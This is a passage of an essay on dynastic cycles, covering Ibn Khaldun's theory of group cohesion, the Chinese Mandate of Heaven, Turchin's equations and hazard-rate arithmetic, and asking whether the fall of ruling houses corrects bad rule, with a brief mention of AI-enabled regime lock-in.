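# Dynastic cycles and the replacement of failed rulers

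## When the fall of a ruling house counts as correction

A dynastic cycle is a pattern in which a ruling house rises, flourishes, decays and gives way to another house that does the same. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, traced the decay of houses to the loss of the group cohesion that had brought them to power. Under the Chinese doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, a house rules by Heaven's grant and loses it by ruling badly. In both accounts, the fall of a house is how a country gets rid of rulers who have stopped ruling well.

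Part of that claim can be tested by checking whether failing houses fell more often than competent ones, and whether the houses that replaced them ruled any better. The answers also affect how much would be lost if a regime could no longer fall, which some writers on artificial intelligence think might happen with the backing of advanced AI. If past falls corrected bad rule, such a regime would end that correction. If they mostly replaced one family with another through war, less would be lost, though a bad regime that nobody could remove would still be bad to live under.

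The philosopher Karl Popper stated a modern version of the idea plainly. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule, and he wanted them to ask instead how to set up a state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed". Democracies solve the problem by letting a majority vote dismiss the government. Popper did not think voters were always right, or even usually right, and he defended the vote only as the best procedure yet invented. Most dynastic cycles fail his test because they involve bloodshed, but they too reflect the idea that the quality of rule over the long run depends on how rulers leave as well as on how they arrive.

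*The Population Ecology of Organizations*, a 1977 paper by the sociologists Hannan and Freeman, argued that firms and other organisations are often too inert to adapt, so models of competition and selection among them may explain more than models of adaptation within them. A ruling house can likewise reform itself, or another house can displace it. From here on, correction means displacement that removes failing rulers more often than competent ones and tends to put better ones in their place. The parallel with firms is loose, because hundreds of firms compete at once while a country usually has one regime at a time. Any selection among regimes therefore happens in sequence, over very few trials.

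### Leaders, regimes and states

The word "fall" can refer to a change of leader, a change of regime or a state collapse. Egypt had a change of leader in 1981, after Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat. Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group went on ruling by the same rules. Iran had a change of regime in 1979, after protests drove out the Shah. Clerics seized power, arrested most of the Shah's senior men who were still in the country and filled the top posts with their own people. In a state collapse, the central government disappears, and for a time nobody rules the country.

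*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) organizes its data on autocracies around these differences. It defines a regime by the basic rules, written or unwritten, about which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua therefore counts as one regime despite several leaders, and the Sandinista government that followed counts as another, although no democracy came between them. The paper codes years without a central government separately from dictatorship. Under this definition of a regime, a dynasty is a regime whose rulers come from one family, so the regime changes when a rival house takes the throne but not when a son succeeds his father.

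Geddes and colleagues counted that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. In monarchies, leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5 percent of leaders lost power in a given year, compared with about 2 percent of regimes. Measuring the life of a dynasty by the reigns of its kings would make it look far more fragile than it was.

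Leaders and regimes do not fall independently. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) points out that a dictator's death is especially likely to throw the regime into crisis if he held great personal power. But a regime can also end while its leader stays. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) gives the example of a military junta that turns itself into a one-party state.

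Lists of states mix these events even more. The largest, Kemp's (2024) *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, gives start and end dates for more than 440 states over some 5,000 years. An end date may mark the ruin of a whole political and economic order, a change of political form such as Rome's passage from republic to empire, or just the replacement of one Chinese house by another. Kemp marks the Chinese cases and writes that separating true collapse from the replacement of an elite would make the list far more useful. The distinction is essential to the question of correction, because a new ruling house might govern better than the last, while the collapse of a state removes a bad ruler without putting anyone in his place.

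Even specialists who define "regime" in the same way must use some judgement in deciding when one has changed. Geddes and her co-authors treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single monarchy. Djuve and colleagues use nearly the same definition but divide that period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister with real power. They also count the weeks of confusion between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate spell. For the years and countries that both data sets cover, Geddes and her co-authors count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Neither count is wrong, but the finer one makes regimes look much shorter-lived, so a figure for how long regimes last means little unless the reader knows what its compilers counted as an end.

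### What turnover has to do

Turnover corrects only if three things hold:

1. Failure raises the chance that someone will try to remove the ruler.
2. The attempt to remove a failing ruler has a fair chance of success.
3. The successor is on average better than the ruler removed, or has learned something from the failure.

Rulers who bring famine and defeat are not always more likely to fall than those who bring peace. According to a review from the Independent Institute, *The Logic of Political Survival*, a book on why leaders keep or lose office, concludes that good policy often shortens a leader's time in power and bad policy often lengthens it. This is because leaders need the support of a particular coalition, which may benefit more from favours than from general prosperity. Where it does, turnover could remove better rulers and keep worse ones. Luck also weakens the link between bad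 rule and removal. A house that falls because the rains failed for five years has not fallen for ruling badly, so its fall is little evidence about its competence.

People can know that a government is incompetent and still be unable to remove it. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues argue in a VoxEU column on bad governments that the difficulty of spotting talent may explain why incompetent people are appointed, but not why they stay once everyone has seen them at work. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) offers one explanation for autocracies. In its model, a leader depends on a group of insiders, the selectorate, and policy is good when they remove leaders who perform poorly. They will do so only if their own hold on power does not depend on that particular leader. Democracies can have a milder version of this problem. Popper disliked proportional representation partly because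 a party that voters have stripped of its majority can stay in government by taking on a small coalition partner.

Besley and Kudamatsu's argument also shows that a regime can correct itself without falling. They report higher leadership turnover in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones, and cases of leaders dying naturally suggest that insiders in the successful ones could name a successor without losing power themselves. A regime may last because its insiders can replace bad leaders in this way.

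The aftermath of a removal is the hardest part to judge. Popper thought that the losing party in a two-party system takes its defeat seriously and looks for new ideas, more urgently after two or three losses in a row, and may return to office improved. A fallen dynasty seldom returns to power, so any lessons from its failure have to be learned by the victors, who may have learned only how to win a war.

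Turnover can help even when the successors are not brilliant, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all new houses rule well and half rule badly, that they never change, and that nobody can tell them apart in advance. A good house has a 1 percent chance of falling each year and a bad one 2 percent. Good houses then last 100 years on average and bad ones 50, so over the long run the country spends two-thirds of its years under good houses. If both kinds were equally likely to fall, the share would be one half. If only one new house in ten were good, with the same chances of falling as in the first case, the share would be about 18 percent. Removing bad houses quickly therefore helps a lot only if their replacements have a reasonable chance of being good.

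The conditions above do not account for the harm done in replacing a ruler. Samuel Kuypers, who describes peaceful replacement as a form of error correction, proposes an extension of Popper's test in *The Cost of Bad Rulers* (2026), under which a good political system keeps the cost of replacing bad rulers low, whether in blood, money or time. A civil war that ends in a slightly better dynasty may meet all the earlier conditions and still leave a generation worse off. Conversely, a ruler who expects to lose his place for ruling badly has a reason to rule well, and a country where that threat is effective might see few removals. Long tenure alone therefore does not show whether people are content to keep a ruler or unable to remove him.

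### The hazard rate, and what "permanent" means

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still standing will end in the coming year. It differs from the share of all regimes that ended at a given age because it counts only regimes that survived to that age. The formula is f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where f(t) is the rate at which the original group of regimes is ending at age t, and F(t) is the share that has ended by then, so 1 − F(t) is the share still standing.

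The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. If a regime has a chance h of ending each year, the share that reaches age t is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, which for small h is very nearly e^(−ht), and the mean life is 1/h years. Take a hazard of 1 in 70. The mean life is 70 years, but half of the regimes are gone after about 49, and only about 6 percent reach 200. Lower hazards give very different pictures:

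| Hazard per year | Mean life | Reach 200 years | Reach 1,000 years | Reach 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 2% | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in 70 (1.4%) | 70 years | 6% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 82% | 37% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Under a constant hazard, a ruling house's age doesn't affect how much longer it can expect to last, a property statisticians call memorylessness. At a hazard of 1 in 70 a year, a house that has stood for 200 years can expect another 70, the same as a new house. *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018), a set of lecture slides, notes that only the exponential family of distributions has this property. Human lifespans don't, because the old are more likely to die than the young, but reigns apparently can. Haywood,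 Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, or a hazard of nearly 7 percent a year. That figure is for individual rulers, and their dynasties had a separate hazard. If dynasties decay with age, their hazard should rise as they get older.

"All political regimes eventually die", Djuve and colleagues write at the start of their paper. This holds for any constant hazard above zero, however small, because the share of regimes still standing shrinks towards zero. Even at 0.01 percent a year, a regime will end after about 10,000 years on average. A regime could last forever only if its hazard kept falling fast enough. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every 50 years, the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum, and nearly half of such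 regimes would never end. If it falls only in inverse proportion to age, so that a regime twice as old has half the yearly risk, the sum grows without limit and every regime eventually ends, though some last extremely long.

For practical purposes, a "permanent" regime is one whose hazard, its yearly chance of breaking down, is close to zero and stays there, and keeping it there is as hard as getting it there. In the data of Djuve and her co-authors, between 1 and 5 percent of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20 percent did in the revolutionary year of 1848. One year at the 1848 rate removes the same share of regimes as 223 years at 0.1 percent. A regime that was nearly safe in ordinary times but exposed in one bad year per century would therefore have a much shorter expected life than its ordinary hazard suggested.

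Correction also becomes much slower if a bad house can make its rule nearly permanent. Suppose that, at a random date in the invented country where half of the new houses rule badly, a technique becomes available that cuts the ruling house's risk of falling to 0.01 percent a year. The country spends a third of its years under bad houses, so there is a one-in-three chance that a bad house gets the technique. That house would then last 10,000 years on average instead of 50. When a regime or its aims become extremely hard to change for a very long time, the condition is called lock-in.

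## Ibn Khaldun's cycle of group cohesion

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) served at several of the North African courts he wrote about, and later became a judge in Cairo. In 1377 he wrote *The Muqaddimah* (2015 edition), the introduction to a long work of history. Its third chapter explains why ruling houses fall. He argued that a house wins power through asabiyya, and that holding power wears asabiyya away. Franz Rosenthal's English translation renders asabiyya as "group feeling". Ibn Khaldun described it as affection and a "willingness to fight and die for each other".

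Ibn Khaldun's word for what falls, *dawla*, can mean either a ruling house or the state it governs. Rosenthal translated it as "dynasty", while *Empires have Their Natural Term*, an extract adapted from Reynold Nicholson's 1922 translation, uses "empire". Ibn Khaldun was mostly describing a change of regime rather than the collapse of a state.

### How hardship leads to power

People in the desert have no walls or garrisons, so they must defend themselves. A man fights harder next to relatives because he would be ashamed to see them harmed, while a man without kin slips away when the battle goes badly. Ibn Khaldun concluded that only groups with strong asabiyya (group cohesion) can survive there. His "Bedouins" include mountain villagers and farmers as well as camel herders, so the theory covers most people living where governments cannot easily reach them.

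Group cohesion doesn't strictly require blood relationship. Ibn Khaldun thought a pedigree was imaginary, and useful only because it brings people into close contact. Clients and allies who have shared a family's life for long enough will fight for it just as its own members do.

A tribal chief leads people who respect him, but he can't force them to obey. If his following grows strong enough, he begins to use force and gains what Ibn Khaldun called royal authority. His group overpowers and absorbs its neighbours, aiming higher as it grows, until it is as strong as the ruling house. A weak house then loses the throne, while a strong one hires the newcomers, who may settle for good pay and lose their own toughness within a few generations.

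Even a weak dynasty rarely falls quickly. Its subjects are used to obeying it, and its horses and weapons frighten poorer opponents. Ibn Khaldun expected years of indecisive fighting before the challengers noticed how far the old dynasty had declined.

### How the ruler loses his own people

The founder of a dynasty owes his throne to his kin and has to share offices and money with them. Ibn Khaldun thought a ruler would inevitably come to want sole control, partly because people are proud and partly because a state with several masters would break up. That ruler might be the founder himself, or it might take until his son or grandson. The ruler's relatives have as good a claim to the throne as he has, so he treats them as rivals, pushes them out of office and eventually kills some of them.

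The ruler then needs protection from his own family, and he turns to clients and hired soldiers. Ibn Khaldun thought them a poor substitute, even if they were loyal. Clients who joined the family before it won power had lived almost as its equals, and everyone took them for relatives, but men who join a reigning king know that they are servants. The old supporters resent being shut out and wait for his luck to change.

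Wealth further weakens the group's cohesion. The next generation grows up behind walls, guarded by others. Its members come to regard army pay as a government allowance, and Ibn Khaldun remarked that men will rarely hire themselves out to die.

Luxury strengthens a dynasty for the first generation or two, because prosperous families have more children and attract more followers. The damage appears once the people who fought for the throne are dead, because the clients who remain never had any authority of their own.

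### Rising taxes and falling revenue

Ibn Khaldun thought that soldiers and the money to pay them were the two foundations of any kingdom, and that both failed together. A new dynasty lives simply and taxes lightly. People expect to keep most of what they earn, so they farm and trade more, and many small payments add up to a large revenue. Later rulers spend more and raise the rates. The increases are gradual, so people accept each new rate as customary, until they compare their taxes with their profits and give up. The ruler sees his income falling and raises the rates again.

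In a hypothetical example, a 10 percent tax on output worth 1,000,000 dinars brings in 100,000. If a 40 percent rate drove most people out of business and cut output to 200,000, the ruler would collect only 80,000. Economists often compare Ibn Khaldun's passage on taxation with the Laffer curve, the modern idea that tax rates can rise so far that revenue falls. Ibn Khaldun was more interested in why a government keeps raising rates past that point. He thought it couldn't stop because its officials and soldiers were used to living well.

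Rising expenses also shrink the army. If a soldier costs 10 dinars, 100,000 dinars in revenue pays for 10,000 men, but at 25 dinars each it pays for only 4,000. Ibn Khaldun argued that cutting expenditure doesn't solve the problem, because the court is the largest customer in the country, and when it stops spending, trade slumps and tax revenue falls again. A ruler who turns to commerce himself makes things worse, since nobody dares to bid against him and the merchants who paid his taxes go out of business.

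### Three generations and five stages

Ibn Khaldun held that a dynasty rarely lasts more than 120 years, or three generations of 40 years each. In the first generation, people still live rough lives and share power. The second is settled and obedient, but it remembers its fathers and hopes to be like them. By the third, as *Empires have Their Natural Term* puts it, the soldiers' horsemanship and uniforms are "but a false show", and the king depends on recruits from outside.

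Ibn Khaldun based his 120-year lifespan for a dynasty on the natural span of a human life, as given by the doctors and astrologers of his time. He took 40 years as a generation because the Israelites spent that long in the wilderness before a new generation could fight for a homeland. He didn't get either number by counting dynasties. Elsewhere he wrote that a family's prestige lasts four generations: the builder, the son who knew him, the imitator and the destroyer. He allowed that some families last five or six.

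He also divided a dynasty's life into five stages, without giving dates for them:

1. The founder overthrows the old house and rules together with the people who fought for him.
2. A ruler takes sole control, excludes his relatives and recruits clients against them.
3. A ruler enjoys the results. He manages the budget, builds cities and monuments, and pays his soldiers properly every month.
4. A contented ruler imitates his predecessors and keeps the peace.
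5. A ruler wastes the treasury on pleasures, promotes unqualified favourites and stops paying his troops.

Government is arguably at its best in the third stage, after the ruler has driven away the people who put his family in power. The ruler who loses the throne may therefore lose it because of decisions that a more capable ancestor made.

The comparison with a human life implies that a dynasty's hazard rate rises with age. This can be tested against the measured life spans of states and dynasties. If the hazard were constant and dynasties lasted 120 years on average, about 28 percent would end within 40 years and about 14 percent would last beyond 240. On Ibn Khaldun's account, both groups should be much smaller.

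### Whether the decay has a cure

Ibn Khaldun compared the decline of a dynasty to old age and said that nothing could cure it. He knew that intelligent rulers notice the symptoms and try to reform, but he thought custom would defeat them. A king whose father wore silk and kept his distance can't put on rough clothes and mix with the crowd, because people would think him mad. It would also be dangerous, because once asabiyya has gone, only ceremony keeps subjects obedient. Ibn Khaldun compared a late recovery to a wick that flares up just before it goes out.

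Ibn Khaldun's own evidence fits this cycle less consistently. To show that injustice ruins a country, he told a story about the Persian king Bahram, whose chief priest pretended to translate a conversation between two owls. The female wanted twenty ruined villages as a wedding gift, and the male promised her a thousand if the king went on ruling as he did. Bahram took farms back from his courtiers and returned them to the people who had worked them. Revenue and the army recovered. If the story is a fair guide to politics, a ruler can sometimes repair the state's finances without losing his throne.

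Ibn Khaldun also made several exceptions to his rule:

- Religion can unite people who would otherwise compete, and a group with a shared faith can defeat a larger and tougher one. It adds to asabiyya but can't replace it, and he had little sympathy for preachers who rebelled without a tribe behind them.
- An old dynasty can survive for a time without asabiyya. After several generations people obey it as they would obey a religious command, and hired soldiers are enough to keep order.
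- Large dynasties last longer, because collapse starts in the outer provinces and takes time to reach the centre.
- In countries with few tribes, government is easy. He gave the Egypt of his day as an example.
- New soldiers from a harder background can give a dynasty a second life.
- A decayed house may stand simply because nobody attacks it.

These exceptions make the theory more realistic but much harder to refute. A dynasty that falls after 120 years fits the rule, and one that lasts 300 may be explained by its size or weak neighbours. The theory still claims that power weakens the cohesion of the people who won it, and that this weakness becomes fatal when a more cohesive rival is nearby.

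### The Almohads, 1147–1269

The Almohads, a Berber dynasty that ruled Morocco and much of Spain, fit the theory well. Their movement began with Ibn Tumart, a preacher among the Masmuda, mountain villagers of the High Atlas. He declared himself the Mahdi, a divinely guided reformer, around 1121. His successor Abd al-Mu'min captured Marrakesh from the previous dynasty, the Almoravids, in 1147, and by 1160 he held North Africa as far as Tunisia. Ibn Khaldun noted that the Zanata, another group of Berbers, had a tougher way of life than the Masmuda but still lost to them, and he credited the Masmuda victory to religion.

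As Ibn Khaldun would have predicted, Abd al-Mu'min then made his own son heir, gave provinces to his other sons, and executed Ibn Tumart's brothers after they rebelled. He also brought Arab tribes he had defeated into his army. His grandson won a great victory over Castile at Alarcos in 1195, and his great-grandson lost to a coalition of Spanish kings at Las Navas de Tolosa in 1212. The next caliph came to the throne as a boy, and the leading men of the regime governed for him.

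Around 1230 the caliph al-Ma'mun crossed from Spain with Christian cavalry that the king of Castile had lent him. He killed many of the Almohad chiefs and publicly rejected Ibn Tumart's teaching, so the dynasty lost much of its religious basis and its original support at about the same time. The governor of Tunis had already broken away, and Tlemcen followed in the 1230s. The Marinids, Zanata from the dry country to the east, had been fighting the Almohads since about 1216. They took Fez in 1248 and Marrakesh in 1269.

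The captures of Marrakesh in 1147 and 1269 are 122 years apart, close to Ibn Khaldun's 120. But the match depends on counting from 1147, when Ibn Tumart's movement was already a quarter of a century old. The tax argument fits less well. Abd al-Mu'min had the land surveyed and put a new tax on it around 1160, in the first generation, when Ibn Khaldun would have expected light taxes.

The heirs of the Almohads fit the timetable less well. Ibn Khaldun joined the court of the Marinid ruler Abu Inan at Fez in the 1350s. Abu Inan's vizier had the ruler killed in 1358, and viziers often controlled the throne after that. This matches Ibn Khaldun's description of late dynasties, in which ministers keep a weak prince amused in his palace and govern in his name. Yet the Marinids lasted until 1465, almost two centuries after they took Marrakesh. The Hafsids, the Almohad governors who had broken away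 in Tunis, ruled there until 1574. Ibn Khaldun said that recruiting Zanata and Arab soldiers had given the Hafsids new life.

### Turchin's model of territory and cohesion

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, put the idea into equations in his book *Historical Dynamics* (2003). The Computational Model Library's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* describes his theory as essentially a formal version of Ibn Khaldun's. But Turchin changed the cause of decay. In his version, cohesion grows where people live beside a very different and threatening group, and fades where they don't. As an empire expands, the threatening border moves away from most of its people, and their cohesion fades.

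The simplest version follows two quantities, an empire's territory A and its average cohesion S, which lies between 0 and 1:

dA/dt = c·A·S·(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r·S·(1 − S)·(1 − A/2b)

In the first equation, a larger and more cohesive empire conquers faster. The term (1 − A/h) reduces its strength as its armies travel further, and h measures how far it can project power. The constant c converts power into land gained, and a is the land that pressure from neighbours would take each year.

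In the second equation, r sets how quickly cohesion changes and b is the width of the border zone in which it grows. If an empire is a strip of land of length A with a hostile frontier at one end, cohesion grows at rate r at the frontier, and the rate falls linearly with distance, reaching zero at b and turning negative beyond it. The average rate over the strip is r·(1 − A/2b), so an empire shorter than 2b gains cohesion and a longer one loses it.

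The empire keeps growing after it passes 2b because its growth depends on the current level of cohesion, S, which is still high. It reaches its greatest extent later, when cohesion is already falling. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* (2015), which extends these equations, also describes cohesion falling before the empire does. Ibn Khaldun similarly traced decline to habits that form during a dynasty's best years.

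An empire could settle at a steady size when A = 2b and S = a / [2bc(1 − 2b/h)], where both rates are zero, provided that this value of S is below 1. If h is greater than 4b, this balance is unstable because a slight increase in territory makes the empire grow faster. The empire can then overshoot, lose cohesion and shrink to nothing. If h is less than 4b, small disturbances die out and the empire can last.

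The value of r determines how quickly cohesion falls. If an empire stays at A = 4b, where the last bracket in the second equation equals −1, and r is 4 percent a year, cohesion takes about 55 years to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and about 110 years to reach 0.1. If r is 2 percent, both periods double. A modeller could therefore reproduce Ibn Khaldun's 120 years by choosing r, so agreement with that figure would be little evidence for the model unless r had been estimated independently first.

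Turchin also simulated a map of many regions, each with its own cohesion. Cohesion rises in regions on a border and decays in the interior, and states attack weaker neighbours. According to the Computational Model Library, an empire collapses when its cohesion falls too far, and a more cohesive group eventually builds another. The pair of equations describes one empire, but the simulation also generates its replacements. *Model 12*, a tutorial that rebuilds the simulation, connects it with cultural group selection, the theory that groups whose customs help them cooperate tend to displace groups that cooperate less.

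Turchin checked his theory against European history by comparing the places where metaethnic frontiers had run with the places where large states later arose, and he reported a close match. *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory*, an online companion to that chapter, provides 19 of the maps. A review at Econlib gives some of his wider examples, including the Mongols, the Russians of Muscovy and the American settlers. This evidence supports the first half of the cycle, on where cohesive conquerors come from. It provides little evidence on whether cohesion then fades in the interior, because testing that would require measuring cohesion over time.

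The model has no taxes, luxury or rival relatives, and no variable for how well anyone governs. Turchin later turned to competition within the elite as a cause of collapse. *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires* adds a second form of cohesion, "metaasabiya". In the resulting model, an empire may fall once, rise again, or rise again and then stabilise, depending on the starting values.

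### Gellner and the Ottoman exception

The anthropologist Ernest Gellner revived Ibn Khaldun's theory in *Muslim Society* (1981). He argued that in the dry lands of North Africa and the Middle East, tribes could defend themselves but needed the towns for trade and crafts. Townspeople needed a government and could not defend themselves, so the tribes supplied the rulers. Gellner added a role for the urban religious scholars. When a dynasty became corrupt, a strict preacher could denounce it and give a tribe outside the walls a reason to unite, much as Ibn Tumart had done. On this view, the cycle depended on having towns worth conquering close to grazing land that governments could not control.

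Gellner recognised that the Ottoman Empire was a serious exception. A single family ruled it from about 1300 to 1922, roughly five times as long as Ibn Khaldun's limit. Tamerlane nearly ended it in 1402, when he captured the sultan Bayezid, and the sultan's sons fought one another until 1413. The dynasty recovered and conquered Constantinople in 1453.

Gellner's explanation was partly how the Ottomans recruited. They took boys from Christian villages, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and officials. These men were cut off from their relatives, and in principle they could not pass their posts to their sons. Their solidarity came from training, and a new group arrived every few years. The dynasty was recruiting tough outsiders before they could conquer it. Ibn Khaldun had seen something similar in Egypt, where rulers bought new slave soldiers because the sons of the earlier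 ones had grown soft, but he expected this only to delay a dynasty's end.

The Ottoman levy system decayed roughly as Ibn Khaldun described. The Janissaries, the infantry corps it supplied, began to marry and enrol their sons, and became an interest group that deposed sultans. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826 and built a new army. The decay had affected an institution that the dynasty could replace, and the family ruled for almost another century.

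This counts against Ibn Khaldun's claim that there is no cure and limits how widely his theory applies. The sociologist Sami Zubaida objected that Gellner had treated a pattern from parts of North Africa as the structure of Muslim society as a whole, when Ottoman cities and their scholars worked differently. The same caution applies to countries without strong tribes on their borders. Ibn Khaldun's exceptions for Egypt and for lands with few tribes suggest he knew that his mechanism needed a supply of challengers.

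### What the cycle corrects

Replacing rulers can correct misrule only if misrule makes them more likely to fall, and Ibn Khaldun explained how it does. Unjust rulers ruin farmers and merchants, lose revenue and eventually become vulnerable because they can no longer pay an army. This process is slow, however, and depends on military strength, so an unjust ruler with a loyal tribe may be safer than a just one whose soldiers have gone soft. A large city can also hide the damage for years, so the people who suffer most from a dynasty's injustice may live long after the ruler who began it.

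Ibn Khaldun did expect new rulers to tax less, be easier to approach, and have more respect for other people's property. He thought they could also arrive in time to save a city from the damage their predecessors had done, though rarely. He cited Fez and Cairo as cities that revived when a later dynasty made them its capital, and Baghdad and Kairouan as cities that decayed because nobody replaced the people they lost.

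Ibn Khaldun attributed the virtues of new rulers to their simple way of life, and he expected their grandchildren to lose those virtues. Some of the conquerors he described fought well together but governed badly. He wrote that Bedouins without the discipline of religion would pull down roofs for tent poles, take craftsmen's work without paying and leave their subjects close to anarchy. In his theory, war favors groups with strong asabiyya, or group cohesion, but they govern well only if their habits also make them moderate rulers.

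New rulers learn from the dynasty they replace. Ibn Khaldun wrote that the Arab caliphs took over the crafts and manners of the Persians they had conquered, and that the Seljuk Turks later took over those of the caliphs. The Arabs who conquered Persia reportedly mistook a pillow for a bundle of rags and used camphor as salt, but their descendants became famous for their cooking, clothes and weddings. New rulers also inherited the expensive habits that, in his account, had helped to ruin the previous dynasty.

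## The Mandate of Heaven and the Chinese dynastic cycle

Ibn Khaldun thought that ruling houses fell because power weakened the loyalties that had put them on the throne. Chinese writers more often blamed the rulers' conduct, and their theory began as the winning side's explanation of a war. Around 1046 BCE the Zhou, a people from the west of present-day China, defeated their overlords, the Shang, at the battle of Muye. The last Shang king died, and the Zhou had to govern a large population that had never thought of them as kings. They told these new subjects that Heaven had once appointed the Shang and had now dismissed them. This doctrine is called the Mandate of Heaven, from the Chinese *tianming*, "Heaven's command".

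### How the Zhou justified their conquest

One of the Zhou speeches survives in the Book of Documents, a collection of early royal proclamations. James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, *Numerous Officers*, is available online at the Chinese Text Project. The Duke of Zhou, a brother of the conqueror, gave the speech to a group of Shang officials whom the new government had moved to a city at Luo.

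The duke started with the Xia, the dynasty that by tradition ruled before the Shang. He said Heaven had warned the last Xia king, but the king grew more dissolute, so Heaven charged Tang, the founder of the Shang, with removing him. The Shang kings kept Heaven's mandate as long as they governed carefully and attended to the sacrifices. Their last king did neither, so Heaven turned to the Zhou, a "small state" that would never have dared to seek the throne on its own.

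A Shang official could hardly reject this argument without also rejecting his former kings' right to rule, and the duke reminded his audience that their archives recorded how the Shang had replaced the Xia. He cited the same precedent in a second proclamation, *Numerous Regions* (Chinese Text Project). The precedent may not be historical, since no Zhou bronze inscription from the first centuries of Zhou rule mentions the Xia, and archaeologists have yet to prove that the Xia dynasty existed.

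The officials complained that the Zhou were not giving them posts, although the Shang had given posts to men who had served the Xia. Speaking for the king, the duke replied that the king employed only the virtuous, and that the officials' lack of work was Heaven's decree and not the king's fault. They could keep their land if they obeyed. If they didn't, the king would inflict Heaven's punishment on them in person.

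The duke also reasoned backwards from the result. He argued that there must have been something wrong with the Shang because Heaven had made them suffer so much. He extended this to the fall of every state, large or small, saying that "in every case reasons can be given". The same argument could be used against the Zhou. Their right to rule depended on good behaviour, so anyone who defeated them could claim that they had behaved badly and lost it.

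### Mencius on removing a tyrant

Seven centuries later the Zhou kings had lost nearly all their power and rival states were fighting over the country. The philosopher Mencius travelled between their courts. The Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang II*, a chapter of the book that bears his name, records several of his conversations with King Xuan of Qi. The king asked whether a minister may kill his sovereign, as the founder of the Zhou had done. Mencius answered that a man who violates benevolence and righteousness is "a mere fellow", and that he had heard of the execution of such a fellow but not of the killing of a king. On this view, a ruler who does the opposite of a king's job is no longer a king.

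Mencius pressed the point in another conversation. He asked the king what a man should do about a friend who had promised to look after his wife and children but let them go cold and hungry. The king said the man should drop him. Mencius then asked about a chief judge who could not control his officers, and the king said he should be dismissed. When Mencius asked what should happen if the whole kingdom was badly governed, the king looked around and changed the subject.

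Mencius held that ministers from the royal family should warn a ruler about his serious faults and, if he repeatedly ignored them, put someone else on the throne. Other ministers could only warn him and then leave. This would correct bad rule without a war, but it depends on the king's relatives, who might want the throne for other reasons.

The king of Qi also suggested to Mencius that victory proved Heaven's support. His army had conquered the neighbouring state of Yan in fifty days, which he thought was beyond human strength, and he feared that Heaven would punish him if he did not annex it. Mencius told him to annex Yan only if its people were pleased. They had greeted his soldiers with food and drink because they hoped to escape a tyrant, and they would turn elsewhere if he made things worse. Qi took Yan anyway, killed and imprisoned its people, and pulled down its ancestral temple.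 Mencius then advised the king to release the captives, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler and withdraw, but the king did not do so, and Yan rebelled.

This is a better test than victory, because a conqueror can win a battle and still fail this test. Mencius also tried to separate misrule from misfortune. He told another king that blaming a famine on the harvest was like stabbing a man and blaming the knife, since a good ruler stores grain and opens the granaries. But he wrote that if the people made their sacrifices properly and floods and droughts still came, they should replace the altars. He held rulers responsible for preparing for disasters and responding to them, but not for the weather.

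### Why a successful revolt counted as proof

Mencius described no procedure for people to register their displeasure, and nobody could observe Heaven's decision directly. But everyone could see whether a rebellion succeeded. Chinese historians therefore took a successful revolt as evidence that the mandate had passed and a failed one as a crime, a view also expressed in the popular saying that the winner becomes a king and the loser becomes an outlaw.

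The reasoning is circular. A house falls because it has lost the mandate, and the evidence that it has lost the mandate is that it fell. Successful rulers used this freely:

- Wang Mang, who took the throne from the Han in 9 CE, fabricated omens to show that Heaven had chosen him.
- In the 970s an official history written for the Song dynasty traced the mandate through five short-lived houses that had each held northern China, including one whose founder was notoriously brutal. The Song had taken power from the last of the five and needed an unbroken line.
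- The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, said that rebels had destroyed the previous house, the Ming, and that they themselves had earned the mandate by defeating those rebels.

The doctrine became awkward for a dynasty once its rule was secure, because it could also justify overthrowing that dynasty. Around 150 BCE, two scholars argued in front of Emperor Jing of the Han about whether Heaven had chosen the founders of the Shang and Zhou or whether they were murderers. One said that a hat belongs on the head however worn it is, meaning that subjects must not overthrow even a bad ruler. The other asked whether the emperor's ancestor had then been wrong to overthrow the Qin. The emperor ended the debate by remarking that a man can know about meat without having eaten horse liver, which was thought to be poisonous. He meant that scholars could leave the question alone.

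In the invented country from the first section, half of the new houses rule well. Every house eventually falls, so half of the fallen houses were good ones, but a historian who believed in the mandate would describe them all as having ruled badly. Because the good houses lasted longer, he could infer something about a house's quality from the length of its rule, but nothing from the mere fact that it ended.

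Real cases are just as hard to interpret. The Later Zhou lost power because a capable ruler died young. Emperor Shizong, an energetic reformer who was winning his wars, died in 959 in his late thirties, leaving a small boy as his heir. Within months the army put one of its generals on the throne. He founded the Song, which governed well by most accounts.

The Mandate of Heaven also affected how sitting emperors behaved. They treated floods, famines and eclipses as warnings, and often responded by examining their own conduct. After a solar eclipse in 178 BCE, Emperor Wen of the Han publicly blamed himself and asked for frank criticism. Although eclipses have nothing to do with the quality of government, the criticism they prompted could help an emperor correct bad policy without being replaced.

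### Land, taxes, factions and rebellion

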